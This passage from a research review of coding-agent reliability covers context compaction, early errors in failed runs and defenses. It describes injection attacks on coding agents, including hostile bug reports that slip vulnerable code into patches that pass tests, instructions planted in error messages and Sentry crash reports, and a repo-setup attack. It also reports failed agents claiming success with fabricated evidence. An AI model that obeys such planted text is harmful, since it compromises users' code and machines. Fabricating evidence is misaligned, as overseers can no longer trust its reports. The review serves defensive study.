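A summary can also misstate a fact. In the hotel example, suppose the agent has found that `calendar.py` uses `count_nights` but has not yet tested the calendar. If it leaves `calendar.py` out of its summary, it may search again, but if it writes that it has checked everything that uses the function, the false statement gives it a reason not to.

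### Continuing with and without the summary

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens immediately after compaction. The tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps rather than to repair a repository. The model MiniMax-M3 carried out the tasks and wrote the summaries, with a context limit of 4,096 tokens, which is very small for a coding agent.

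The researchers restored the apps to their state at 590 points where compaction had occurred. From each point, they let the agent continue for up to five actions, several times with the fuller history and several times with the new summary and the most recent turn. This produced 4,640 continuations. At later compaction points, the fuller history itself began with an earlier summary, so the comparison measured only what was lost in the latest compaction.

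Agents with the summary made more calls that caused errors and repeated more of their earlier calls. On the first action, the summary added 0.108 errors per continuation, or about one extra error in every nine continuations. Repeated calls rose more slowly at first, then increased from the second action on. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent first makes errors because information is missing and then works to recover it. A repeated call may be the best way to recover a lost fact, so it is not necessarily a mistake.

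*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) re-analyzed 590 points at which an agent continued from either its full history or a summary. At 344 of them, the continuations from the summary had more errors or repetitions within three actions. Each point had only three to five continuations per condition, so some of the 344 could be chance. In one case, the agent was reading payment requests and had stored some of them in Python variables. None of its five continuations from the full history caused an error or repeated a call in the first three actions. Four of the five from the summary tried to use variables that the summary described but that weren't defined, got an error and fetched the first page of requests again.

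Min and colleagues also tested whether the summary preserved the influence of recent events. They compared the agent's likely next actions given the full history with those given altered versions of it. The difference, where 0 means none, was 0.149 when the latest events remained word for word after an older summary, 0.233 when a new summary included them, and 0.289 when they were missing entirely. By this measure, the new summary kept about 40% of the original text's influence. The experiment doesn't show whether the summary dropped the relevant facts, distorted them or kept them in a form that the agent failed to use.

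Compaction made success on whole tasks less reliable. On a separate set of 168 AppWorld tasks, compaction with a common summarizing prompt lowered the average success rate from 85.7% to 71.4%. Across two runs of each task, the share solved both times fell by 17.9 points, while the share solved at least once fell by 10.7 points.

### Frequent delays and rare serious harm

A few extra calls may not change the result of a task, so in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), Min, Wu and colleagues followed 197 compaction points to the end of the task. For each point, they ran nine continuations from the earlier context and nine from the summary. They allowed no further compaction, so the comparison isolated the effect of a single summary.

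The summary lengthened the rest of the run at 151 points, but by more than five steps at only 12. At 11 points, it lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Most summaries did little harm, but a few did serious damage. When a summary came before a failure, it was usually not the cause. In runs that had originally failed, 43 of 67 summaries made no difference to the success rate. In runs that had originally succeeded, 27 of 130 summaries still lowered the success rate.

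The harmful summaries are hard to predict. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to do so from the agent's earlier actions. One simple rule would have avoided 21% of the points where compaction was harmful while still allowing 84% of compactions, but blocking the same share of compactions at random would have avoided 16%.

### Summaries in coding work

Evidence from repositories is more limited. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports how Kimi K2.7 behaved on SWE-bench Verified with different ways of shortening its history. With its full history, the model spent about 11 steps per task rereading files. Deleting old tool results added 3.8 to 5.0 such steps, while summarizing the history added 2.4. Agents given summaries also opened slightly fewer new files.

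The paper's explanation is that a deleted result leaves a visible gap, which prompts the agent to read the file again, while a plausible summary discourages it from checking. Xu and colleagues similarly found that a false tool description did more harm than a missing tool. But agents would also reread files less if the summaries contained what they needed, and counting steps can't show which explanation is right.

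Coding agents have an advantage because much of their progress is saved in files. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compared the effects of compaction, which summarizes an agent's history, at successive stages of a task. At later stages, performance improved on coding tasks but fell on search tasks, although the history grew in both. The paper suggests that coding progress can survive in the environment, whereas facts from a search may exist only in the conversation. Later stages may also be easier for a coding agent because less work remains.

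The files may not record why the agent chose an approach. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) examined whether a coding agent continued in the direction it had chosen before compaction. The agent did so in all 15 runs that kept the full history, but much less often with the two methods that discarded the most. Losing direction is harmful if the original plan was sound, but it could give the agent a chance to reconsider a plan based on a wrong diagnosis, provided the summary doesn't repeat that diagnosis as fact.

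## Hostile text in issues and tool results

In the experiments on false suggestions and conflicting edits, researchers chose inputs that would make the task's tests fail, but an attacker usually wants the tests to pass. If an agent fixes the reported bug and adds a security hole in the same patch, it has no failed test to make it look again, and a project that merges passing patches automatically will accept the hole along with the fix.

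An attacker also spends very little searching for wording that works. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) generated hostile bug reports with a small open-weight model for about $0.0003 each. Processing a report with SWE-agent cost $0.87 on average.

### Commands and false requirements

Some hostile text tells the agent to do something immediately, such as send a password file to an outside server. Other text is written to look like part of the task, such as a compatibility rule or a helper function that the fix supposedly needs. The agent then writes the harmful code into the project, where an attacker can exploit it after release. An agent could refuse all commands from strangers, but many bug reports contain requirements from strangers, so it can't refuse all of those.

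*SecPO* (2026) describes an attack on a model that its researchers had trained to resist injected instructions. The user asked the model to repair a Python environment. A README file in the project described an unrelated piece of code with weak cryptography as necessary for the tests. The model wrote and ran that code, and also completed the repair. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks in this evaluation, the user's task was also completed, so a finished task is poor evidence that no attack took place.

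### Issues that keep the real bug

*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) presents SWExploit, a method that turns real bug reports into hostile ones. In this scenario, the attacker can submit issues and see the resulting patches, but can't change the code, the tests or the agent. The project either merges any patch that passes its tests or has a careless reviewer.

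The researchers used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 smaller repair tasks. A language model rewrote each issue to include false technical details while still describing the bug. These details made an extra branch of code that would run only on particular inputs look like part of the repair. The model then revised the issue up to ten times, depending on whether the agent had added the vulnerable code and connected it to the program.

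Chen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of agent and model, using three agents with up to five Claude and Gemini models each. On average, the agents repaired 34.5% of the bugs when given the original issues and 30.5% when given the hostile ones. The repair rate did not fall for three of the combinations, but it fell by ten percentage points for two others. Among the patches that passed the tests, 71% to 91% contained the vulnerable code and a call to it.

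The 91% comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which repaired only 11% of the bugs, so the attack produced a working but vulnerable patch on about 10% of all tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent repaired 45% of the bugs, and 87% of those patches were vulnerable, so the attack succeeded on 39% of all tasks.

An attacker cannot always exploit vulnerable code. The researchers ran the patched programs with inputs meant to trigger the added branch, and they triggered it in between 10% and 73% of the correct patches, or 41% on average. They tried only a limited set of inputs, so the true share could be higher.

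### Measuring the repair and the attack separately

SWExploit adjusts each issue to a particular agent. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes an attacker who doesn't know which agent the project uses and can only influence the text of an issue. Its benchmark, SWEADV, has 750 hostile issues, made from 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks and five types of weakness, including unsafe command execution and weak hashing.

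Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the issues, and a trial agent based on the same model attempted each one. The researchers kept an issue if the trial patch contained the vulnerable behavior and called it from the repaired code, whether or not the patch fixed the bug. An issue's inclusion in the benchmark therefore does not show that the attack leaves a working repair. The main experiment measured the vulnerable behavior and the success of the repair separately.

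Three other models then attempted the issues in mini-SWE-agent. The table gives the share of runs with each result.

| Model | Bug fixed, original issue | Bug fixed, hostile issue | Vulnerability added | Bug fixed and vulnerability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

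These figures imply that whether a run passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it added the vulnerability. For GPT-5-Mini, 83% of the runs that passed added the vulnerability, compared with 80% of those that failed. The corresponding shares were 74% and 78% for MiniMax-M2.5, and 76% and 77% for DeepSeek-R.

GPT-5-Mini repaired more bugs with the hostile issues than with the original ones. Trad and colleagues suggest that the added implementation details helped the model. Some of the gain may be due to chance, because the rate for original issues comes from only 150 runs.

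Trad and colleagues also ran 100 SWExploit tasks on the same three models, and only 19% to 26% of runs produced a working but vulnerable patch. This is a weak check on the original result because SWExploit had adjusted its issues to other models, and the team had to reconstruct the issues for four of the five types of weakness. The selected tasks were also unusually easy, since the models repaired about 95% of them.

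Claude Opus 4.5 attempted only the 206 issues that had misled all three of the other models. It produced a working but vulnerable patch in 85.4% of these runs. Trad and colleagues suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions better. The experiment can't show that, since Opus wasn't tested on any issue that one of the weaker models had resisted.

### Why the tests still pass

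Suppose a hostile user reports the October overcharge in the hotel example and correctly blames `count_nights`. The report also includes an invented requirement for partner hotels. The agent diagnoses the bug correctly, changes `count_nights` to compare calendar dates, and adds the partner feature, which opens a security hole. The invoice and the calendar now both show two nights, and the hidden test of `count_nights` passes despite the hole.

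No existing test uses the partner feature, because the tests predate it. The agent may write its own test, but that test would probably check that the feature works as the report describes, and it does. To expose the hole, someone would have to test what the feature must never allow. The reported bug is gone, whereas after an honest but wrong report the bug usually remains and a test can reveal it.

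The experiment by Przymus and colleagues suggests that tests are better at detecting patches that remove a protection than patches that add something dangerous. They submitted 51 hostile reports to SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, using copies of five Python projects. In 46 cases the patch did what the attacker wanted, and 35 of the 51 patches caused no new test failures.

Fourteen reports called for the removal of an earlier security fix. Ten of the resulting patches made more tests fail, although three of those stayed within the number of failures that the project tolerates. Another 24 reports called for new harmful code in the project or its tests, and only four of those patches made more tests fail. The difference is large, though the numbers are small. Developers may already have written tests for the earlier fix, but they can't have written any for code that nobody had yet proposed.

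### Error messages as instructions

Hostile text seems to be far more effective in an error message than in an issue because the agent reads the error message while looking for a way to recover, whereas it reads the issue before it has done anything. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a service that the agent must use, such as another team's server or test system. The attacker can choose the service's error messages but has no access to the agent's machine.

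The researchers placed the same hostile text in three locations and made sure it entered the agent's context each time. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in mini-SWE-agent.

| Location of the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log relevant to the task | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message after the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

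The wording was identical, so the difference must come from how the text reached the agent. Agents usually benefit from treating an error message as a guide to the next step, and an attacker can exploit that habit. Recency may also contribute. In Anthropic's experiments with security exercises, a reminder had more influence when it was the last item in the context, which is often where an error message appears.

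In a larger test with ten attacks, five models and four programming languages, 94.8% of 3,000 attempts succeeded. The success rate was lower on commercial agents, but still 61.3% on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code.

### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

Researchers have also shown this weakness outside benchmarks. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes "agentjacking", an attack that uses the error-tracking service Sentry. Applications use a key to send crash reports to Sentry, and this key is often visible in a website's public code, so outsiders can submit false reports. Tenet put instructions in such reports. When a developer told a coding agent to fix the errors listed in Sentry, the agent received the false report as a tool result and ran Tenet's code with the developer's permissions.

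Tenet found 2,388 organizations with keys that would accept false reports. This figure measures exposure, not successful attacks, and some of these organizations may not connect a coding agent to Sentry. More than 100 agents acted on Tenet's reports, including some at large companies.

Tenet's success rate in controlled tests was 85%, but accounts differ on which agents that figure covers. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, applies it to the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, whereas Forkast gives it for Claude Code alone. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, ran all of these tests itself. The tests were demonstrations, although some reached real companies.

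According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop the attack. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, and added a filter for one specific piece of text.

An attack can succeed without the harmful text ever entering the agent's context. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), from Mozilla's 0DIN team, describes a repository with no obviously malicious code. The researchers asked Claude Code to get the project running. The program stopped with an ordinary error message that named a setup step, and the agent ran that step. The setup then fetched harmful instructions from elsewhere, which gave the researchers control of the machine.

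The agent never received those instructions, so it could not have recognized them. To notice that the setup would run whatever it downloaded, the agent would have had to read the setup code first. This was a single proof of concept, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

Some confirmed attacks on software projects don't involve a misled coding agent. Cohen (2026) reports that an account called hackerbot-claw attacked the automated build systems of six open-source projects in February 2026. It ran its own code in three of them and took over the repository of the security tool Trivy. These compromises aren't evidence that hostile text changed an agent's repair.

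An attack chain on the coding tool Cline is closer to the experiments. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, relays Adnan Khan's account of how it started from the title of an issue. Cline had set up Claude Code to sort new issues, and the agent could run commands whenever any user opened one.

### What defenses cost

A defense can prevent attacks by preventing the agent from working, so Joos and Pradel (2026) measured both how well defenses blocked attacks and how much they interfered with the agent's work in *AgentBouncer*. They combined 340 attacks with SWE-bench Verified tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna in mini-SWE-agent. The attacks came through the request, a malicious tool, a planted script or the repository's own code. The last column of the table comes from 85 tasks without an attack.

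| Defense | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| LlamaGuard on the prompt | Screens the request before the run | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Drift | Compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | Stops a program after a suspicious event | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentSpec | Blocks tool calls that match fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% |
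| LlamaGuard on tool calls | Screens each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentBouncer | Judges operations before the system carries them out | 10.6% | 72.9% |

With only 85 tasks, differences of a few points in the last column mean little. But the figure clearly collapsed when LlamaGuard screened tool calls, because it blocked 72% of harmless calls. AgentSpec did less obvious harm through a rule that blocked Python, so agents had to submit mostly untested code and lost their main way of finding their own mistakes.

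Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge whether an operation is safe and necessary for the task. It added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task. It protects the machine and doesn't aim to judge the quality of the patch. The hostile requirements in SWEADV would probably get past it, because the agent can meet them just by editing source files, which is its job.

Warnings in the prompt have worked less well. Fu and colleagues found that general warnings gave little protection, and that explicit bans on certain operations stopped many attacks but also made agents refuse a lot of legitimate work.

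Another option is to screen issues before the agent receives them. The best single filter that Przymus and colleagues tested, a prompt for o4-mini, flagged 24 of the 51 hostile reports and 3 of 100 real issues from one project. If only one issue in 1,000 were hostile, this filter would still flag about 30 harmless ones and would catch the hostile one less than half the time. GPT-4.1-mini did worse with the same prompt, flagging 12 hostile reports and 34 real issues.

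Chen and colleagues tried rewording each issue before the agent received it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of correct patches that were vulnerable fell only from 80% to 76%, and the share of bugs repaired also fell, from 42% to 39%.

Checking the finished patch also missed many attacks. On SWEADV, the code scanner Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% of the working but vulnerable patches, and another scanner, Bandit, flagged 10% to 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best detector, classifying 75.8% of cases correctly when given the issue, the patch and the scan results. That figure combines missed attacks with false alarms, so it doesn't show how many ordinary repairs the detector would wrongly flag.

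Trad and colleagues sampled 600 attacks that such detectors had missed and used GPT-5.4 to classify the detectors' explanations. In 359 cases, the detector had accepted the harmful addition as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. In another 161, it had looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent, which a competent attacker would leave out.

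## The course of an early error within one run

Coding agents make many errors that no attacker or experimenter planted. In one study of 1,184 failed runs, half had made their decisive error by step 7, often with no error message to reveal it. Most successful runs also contained errors, though. In another study, some agents wrote a correct fix, then broke it and failed.

### Three points in a failed run

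In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,794 runs, 610 successful and 1,184 failed, on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. The runs used three scaffolds and seven models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No combination of model and scaffold solved more than 45% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then read the full record and decided the final labels. The researchers left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, so the results may miss agents that got stuck until their time ran out.

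In each failed run, they marked three points.

| Point | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that, looking back over the run, determined its failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | The step after which the run shows no successful recovery | about 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output that shows something has gone wrong | about 16 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through. It was not always the agent's first error, because the agent may have corrected earlier ones. A visible sign can come before lock-in. More than a quarter of failed runs never produced a visible sign, so the median of 16 covers only the runs that did.

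The median window for correcting a decisive error before lock-in was one step, although these two medians are about five steps apart. Both results are right, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. Five invented runs show how this can happen.

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Steps between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 20 | 17 |
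| C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| E | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

The median decisive error comes from run C and the median lock-in from run D, so subtracting one from the other compares two different runs.

In the real data, 39% of failed runs locked in at the decisive error, while 44% had a window of three steps or more before lock-in and 20% had more than ten. The median window of one step does not show this spread. Zhao and colleagues' statement that visible signs typically emerge around ten steps after the decisive error also compares two medians, so it may leave out a similar spread.

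The researchers note that lock-in means only that the agent did not recover, and that recovery may still have been possible. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted failed runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* and found that labels chosen with knowledge of the outcome can also miss the step where the agent's chances of success fell.

### A directory change that failed silently

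One task required GPT-5 to build a website inside a git repository, a project folder whose history the program git records. At step 2, the agent ran a command that was supposed to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and GPT-5 assumed it had worked, but the agent was still in `/app`, the folder where it had started. If its search finds no repository, a command written this way leaves the agent in the same folder and prints no error.

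The run locked in at step 6, when the agent began to build the site in the wrong folder. It wrote pages there from step 7 to step 22, and none of these commands failed, because the agent could write files in either folder. At step 23, the agent tried to add its work to the project's history and got a git error saying that the folder was not a repository. This was the first visible sign of the problem, and it came 21 steps after the decisive error and 17 after lock-in.

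Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake. Moving the finished pages into a repository at step 23 might still have saved the run. The lock-in label at step 6 therefore describes only what this agent did, and another agent might have recovered later.

### What caused the decisive errors

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption (a "false premise") | 30.7% |
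| Lacking knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Carrying out a reasonable approach incorrectly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues classify 57.9% of the decisive errors as "epistemic", meaning that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Epistemic errors were the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, making up between 44% and 80% of the decisive errors in each.

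In one such run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder, `/srv/shared`, on a system without `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. At step 2, the agent ran one line that created the folder without `sudo` and then used `sudo` to add a group of users. The system reported that it could not find `sudo`. It runs the second half of such a line only if the first half succeeds, so the error implied that the folder already existed. Gemini instead concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, and eventually set it up in the wrong place.

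This case also shows that causes can be hard to tell apart. The researchers count it as a false premise, but it could also be called a gap in knowledge, because an agent that knew the rule about two-part commands would have understood the message. The two reviewers of each run agreed closely on the causes, but both had started from the same draft by Claude, which may have brought their answers closer together.

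### Why decisive errors tend to come early

The median first uncorrected error can come early even if early steps are no more dangerous than later ones. Suppose each step of a 27-step run has the same 4% chance of introducing an error that the agent never corrects. About 33% of runs then succeed, close to the 34% in this study, and the median failed run makes its first uncorrected error at step 10. The observed median of 7 is only slightly earlier. A mix of easy and hard tasks would also make the median earlier, because runs on hard tasks tend to go wrong sooner.

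The step numbers may not carry over to newer models either. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) compared models on 110 repository tasks in the same kind of scaffold. GPT-5.4 took 24.4 actions per run on average, GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8 and Claude Opus 5 took 47.6. Step 7 would be past the middle of a typical GPT-5.6 Sol run but near the start of an Opus 5 run. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.5 from medium to its highest tested level also lengthened its runs, from 24.2 actions to 43.4 on average.

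### Errors that agents corrected

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one observable error, so an agent that makes a mistake does not necessarily fail.

Most runs with an error failed. The 71% is a share of successful runs only. About 433 successful runs contained an error, as did all 1,184 failed runs, so about 27% of the runs with an error succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure. People marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs on software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed it.

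Rahman's team also found that agents repairing software often missed their mistakes when reasoning but recovered after feedback such as test results revealed them. Agents doing command-line tasks more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. Zhao's team studied only command-line tasks, so its results may understate how well agents recover during repository repair.

In the data from Rahman and colleagues, a step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of this clustering, and an agent that builds on a mistake will also take several wrong steps because of it.

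Warning signs appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. In 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones, the agent responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible. Zhao and colleagues infer that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on a sign than on whether one appears.

The comparison exaggerates this difference. A successful run never locks in, so the agent can respond at any point. In a failed run, a response is counted only if it comes before lock-in, but 39% of failed runs locked in at the decisive error itself, and in many others the first sign came too late. Some agents clearly did ignore useful warnings, since doing so made up 4.1% of decisive errors, but the gap between 92% and 37% does not measure how often this happened.

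### What agents did after lock-in

Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. The table sorts all failed runs by what the agent mainly did with its remaining steps. The third column gives each behavior's share of all steps agents took after lock-in.

| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
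| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Giving up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem detected an error but misidentified its cause. In the hotel example, such an agent might find that the calendar still shows three nights and add a correction to `calendar.py`, then another to the monthly report, without fixing `count_nights`, which still returns three. Each repair looks sensible and removes one symptom, which may be why this behavior lasted longest.

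Successful recovery attempts took a median of five steps, and failed ones took a median of 12. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents limit the length of their recovery attempts. The figures only partly support this advice, because a successful attempt stops when it succeeds, while a failed one continues until the agent gives up or the run ends. Failed attempts would therefore last longer even if every extra step offered the same chance of success.

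Fabrication was more common than the table suggests. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point supported a claimed result with false evidence, though this was often not its main activity. In 84% of these runs the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median start was the lock-in step. The researchers conclude that fabrication results from failure and does not cause it. The timing fits that conclusion, but it partly follows from how lock-in is defined. Lock-in is the point where useful attempts end, and an agent that invents a result has usually stopped trying to obtain a real one. Some of these agents might still have had a workable option when they began to fabricate.

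### Detecting failure during the run

The labels rely on hindsight, so Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could recognize failure while a run was in progress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run without knowing the outcome and judged whether the run had already locked in. The test used 2,659 partial records from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

The monitor caught 18.2% of failures when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the main requirements. About 82% of its warnings were correct, and it flagged only 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs. But it gave a warning before lock-in for fewer than one in ten failures, so it mostly confirmed failures that had already happened.

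The requirements helped most with errors that look normal to an uninformed reader. Detection of ignored requirements rose from 3% to 22%, and detection of false premises from 15% to 32%. Detection of obstacles in the environment, which tend to produce error messages, rose only from 38% to 42%.

A monitor that could run commands might do better than these results suggest, since this one could only read the record. In the website task, it would have had to guess from an empty output that the agent was in the wrong folder, while running one command would have shown whether it was.

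### Why crashes are a poor guide

Some errors produce an error message during the run. *Beyond Final Code* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2026) counted the Python error messages that eight agents from late 2024 and January 2025 encountered in 3,977 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The agents solved 54.6% of tasks in runs with at least one such error and 54.4% in runs with none. The number of errors in a run mattered more than whether there were any.

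| Python errors in the run | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4% |
| 1–2 | 58.6% |
| 3–5 | 54.9% |
| 6–10 | 52.1% |
| 11–15 | 37.2% |
| 16–20 | 28.0% |
| More than 20 | 22.6% |

One or two errors may be a good sign. Agents often write a script to reproduce the reported bug, and if the bug is a crash, a successful reproduction ends in an error message. A long series of errors probably means that the agent is stuck, the task is hard, or both. The study does not separate these explanations and presents the link as a correlation.

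Agents fixed some errors much more readily than others. A missing Python module was the most common problem, but only 14% of these errors recurred within the same run. In Django projects, violations of a database's rules recurred in 58% of cases, although there were only 26 cases. Few errors survived to the end. Chen and colleagues found just 51 cases in which an error from the agent's own run appeared again in the final tests, compared with 1,832 unsolved attempts. They counted only errors whose messages matched, so they may have missed some, but most of the final failures did not come from a crash the agent had already seen and left unfixed.

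The length of a run is an equally doubtful sign. Several studies, including *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found that failed runs are longer, which could suggest that errors pile up. For each of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. But when they compared runs on the same task, successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. Agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds.

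### Where failed and successful runs diverge

Comparing a failed run with a successful run on the same task removes much of this problem. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool called TraceProbe, which converts records from different scaffolds into a common list of actions, lines up two runs, and marks where they differ. The researchers applied it to 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 in three scaffolds.

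The choice of files was a weak clue to failure. When GPT-5.4 failed in one scaffold and succeeded in another, the two runs differed noticeably in the files they searched, read or edited in 95% of cases, but so did 93% of all the pairs of GPT-5.4 runs compared across those scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4.6 the difference was larger, with 38.5% for failures and 18.6% overall. Its failed runs also differed more near the end, where the tool looks for abandoned attempts and work in an inefficient order. The tool found these late differences in 38.5% of the comparisons with failures and 13.6% overall.

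At a finer level, the failed run worked on different functions from the successful one in 17% to 52% of cases, depending on which setups the researchers compared. In the other cases, the agent worked on much the same functions and still failed. Where the functions did differ, the first difference came a median of about 20 steps before the failed run ended, which left time to correct it. A difference is not necessarily an error, since another route may also lead to a solution, so Shu and colleagues use these points to decide where to look and do not treat them as causes of the failure.

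The most consistent warning pattern found within single runs was a "search loop", in which an agent searches or reads at least ten times in a row without editing or testing anything. Search loops occurred in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. They were twice as common on hard tasks as on easy ones, so task difficulty may explain much of the gap. Because so many successful runs contain a search loop, it is poor grounds for stopping an agent.

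### Failing after reaching the right code

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how far agents got before failing. They compared 16,758 runs with the developers' own fixes to see which of the relevant files and functions each agent had opened and edited. On SWE-bench Verified, agents using the five stronger models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and three versions of Qwen3) with the scaffolds SWE-agent and OpenHands had edited at least half of the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failed runs.

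This result depends on the benchmark. On PolyBench Verified, which includes Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, the same models running in SWE-agent got that far in only 21% to 33% of their failures. More often, they missed the right file or function. The right code may be unusually easy to find in SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI found that leading models could recall details of some of its tasks.

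Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 failures in which SWE-agent had reached the right functions. In 33%, the agent found the right place but used the wrong logic. Another 39.7% were what they call coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the right code but then stops working coherently toward a fix. In most of these (29.1% of the 914), the agent edited the right file at least three times without settling on anything close to the developers' fix.

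In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years. It found the right file and changed the right lines, but with the wrong logic, and then rewrote them. Its next two edits failed because they targeted text it had already changed. It then gave up on the file and submitted a change to an unrelated one.

Repeated edits do not show that these agents had a solution and lost it, although the name "coherence collapse" suggests this. GPT-5 never had a correct fix in this run, and an early misunderstanding of the code would explain the record of its edits just as well.

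### Losing a correct fix

In the remaining 97 of the 914 failed runs (10.6%), the agent wrote something that resembled the developers' fix and later overwrote or damaged it. These runs are the main challenge to the view that early errors decide the outcome. In five of them, the intermediate version matched the developers' fix except for spacing. The researchers recovered these versions from the records and ran the benchmark's tests on them, and all five passed.

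One of the five came from Qwen3-32B. Django was applying a length check to text fields even when no maximum length existed. At step 34, the agent added the missing condition exactly as the developers had. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same repair again by replacing a larger block of code, and accidentally deleted a line that stored another setting. This broke the text field altogether. The final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

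Any errors in the first 34 steps of this run did no lasting harm, because the code would have passed at that point. The decisive error was the unnecessary second repair. This agent would have succeeded if it had stopped earlier, whereas the agent in the website task needed to check more.

Such cases are rare in the data. The five proven ones make up 0.3% of the 1,607 failures that Kim and colleagues classified for SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Another 25 were nearly identical to the developers' fix, bringing the share to about 2%. Most of the other 67 matched it only in part and may never have worked. But the method is based on similarity to one particular fix, so it would miss an agent that wrote a different correct solution and then broke it.

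The data from Zhao and colleagues also include late decisive errors. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error came at step 7 or later. The mean was step 12, raised by a minority of much later errors. Their study and the one by Kim and colleagues also cover different work. A command-line task often starts with a choice of folder or tool that everything else depends on. A repository repair may depend on a few lines that the agent can get right at one step and ruin at another.

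A long history does not seem to cause agents to ruin a nearly correct fix. Among the 914 failures, such damage accounted for about 10% to 11% in both short and long runs. Repeated unsuccessful editing rose from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest, but repeated editing itself makes runs longer.

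## Testing whether an early error caused the failure

Researchers who label the decisive error in a failed run already know how the run ended. They can show that the agent made the error and then failed, but other agents make similar errors and succeed. To find out whether an error mattered, researchers have to rerun the agent from that point without the error.

### What a finished log leaves open

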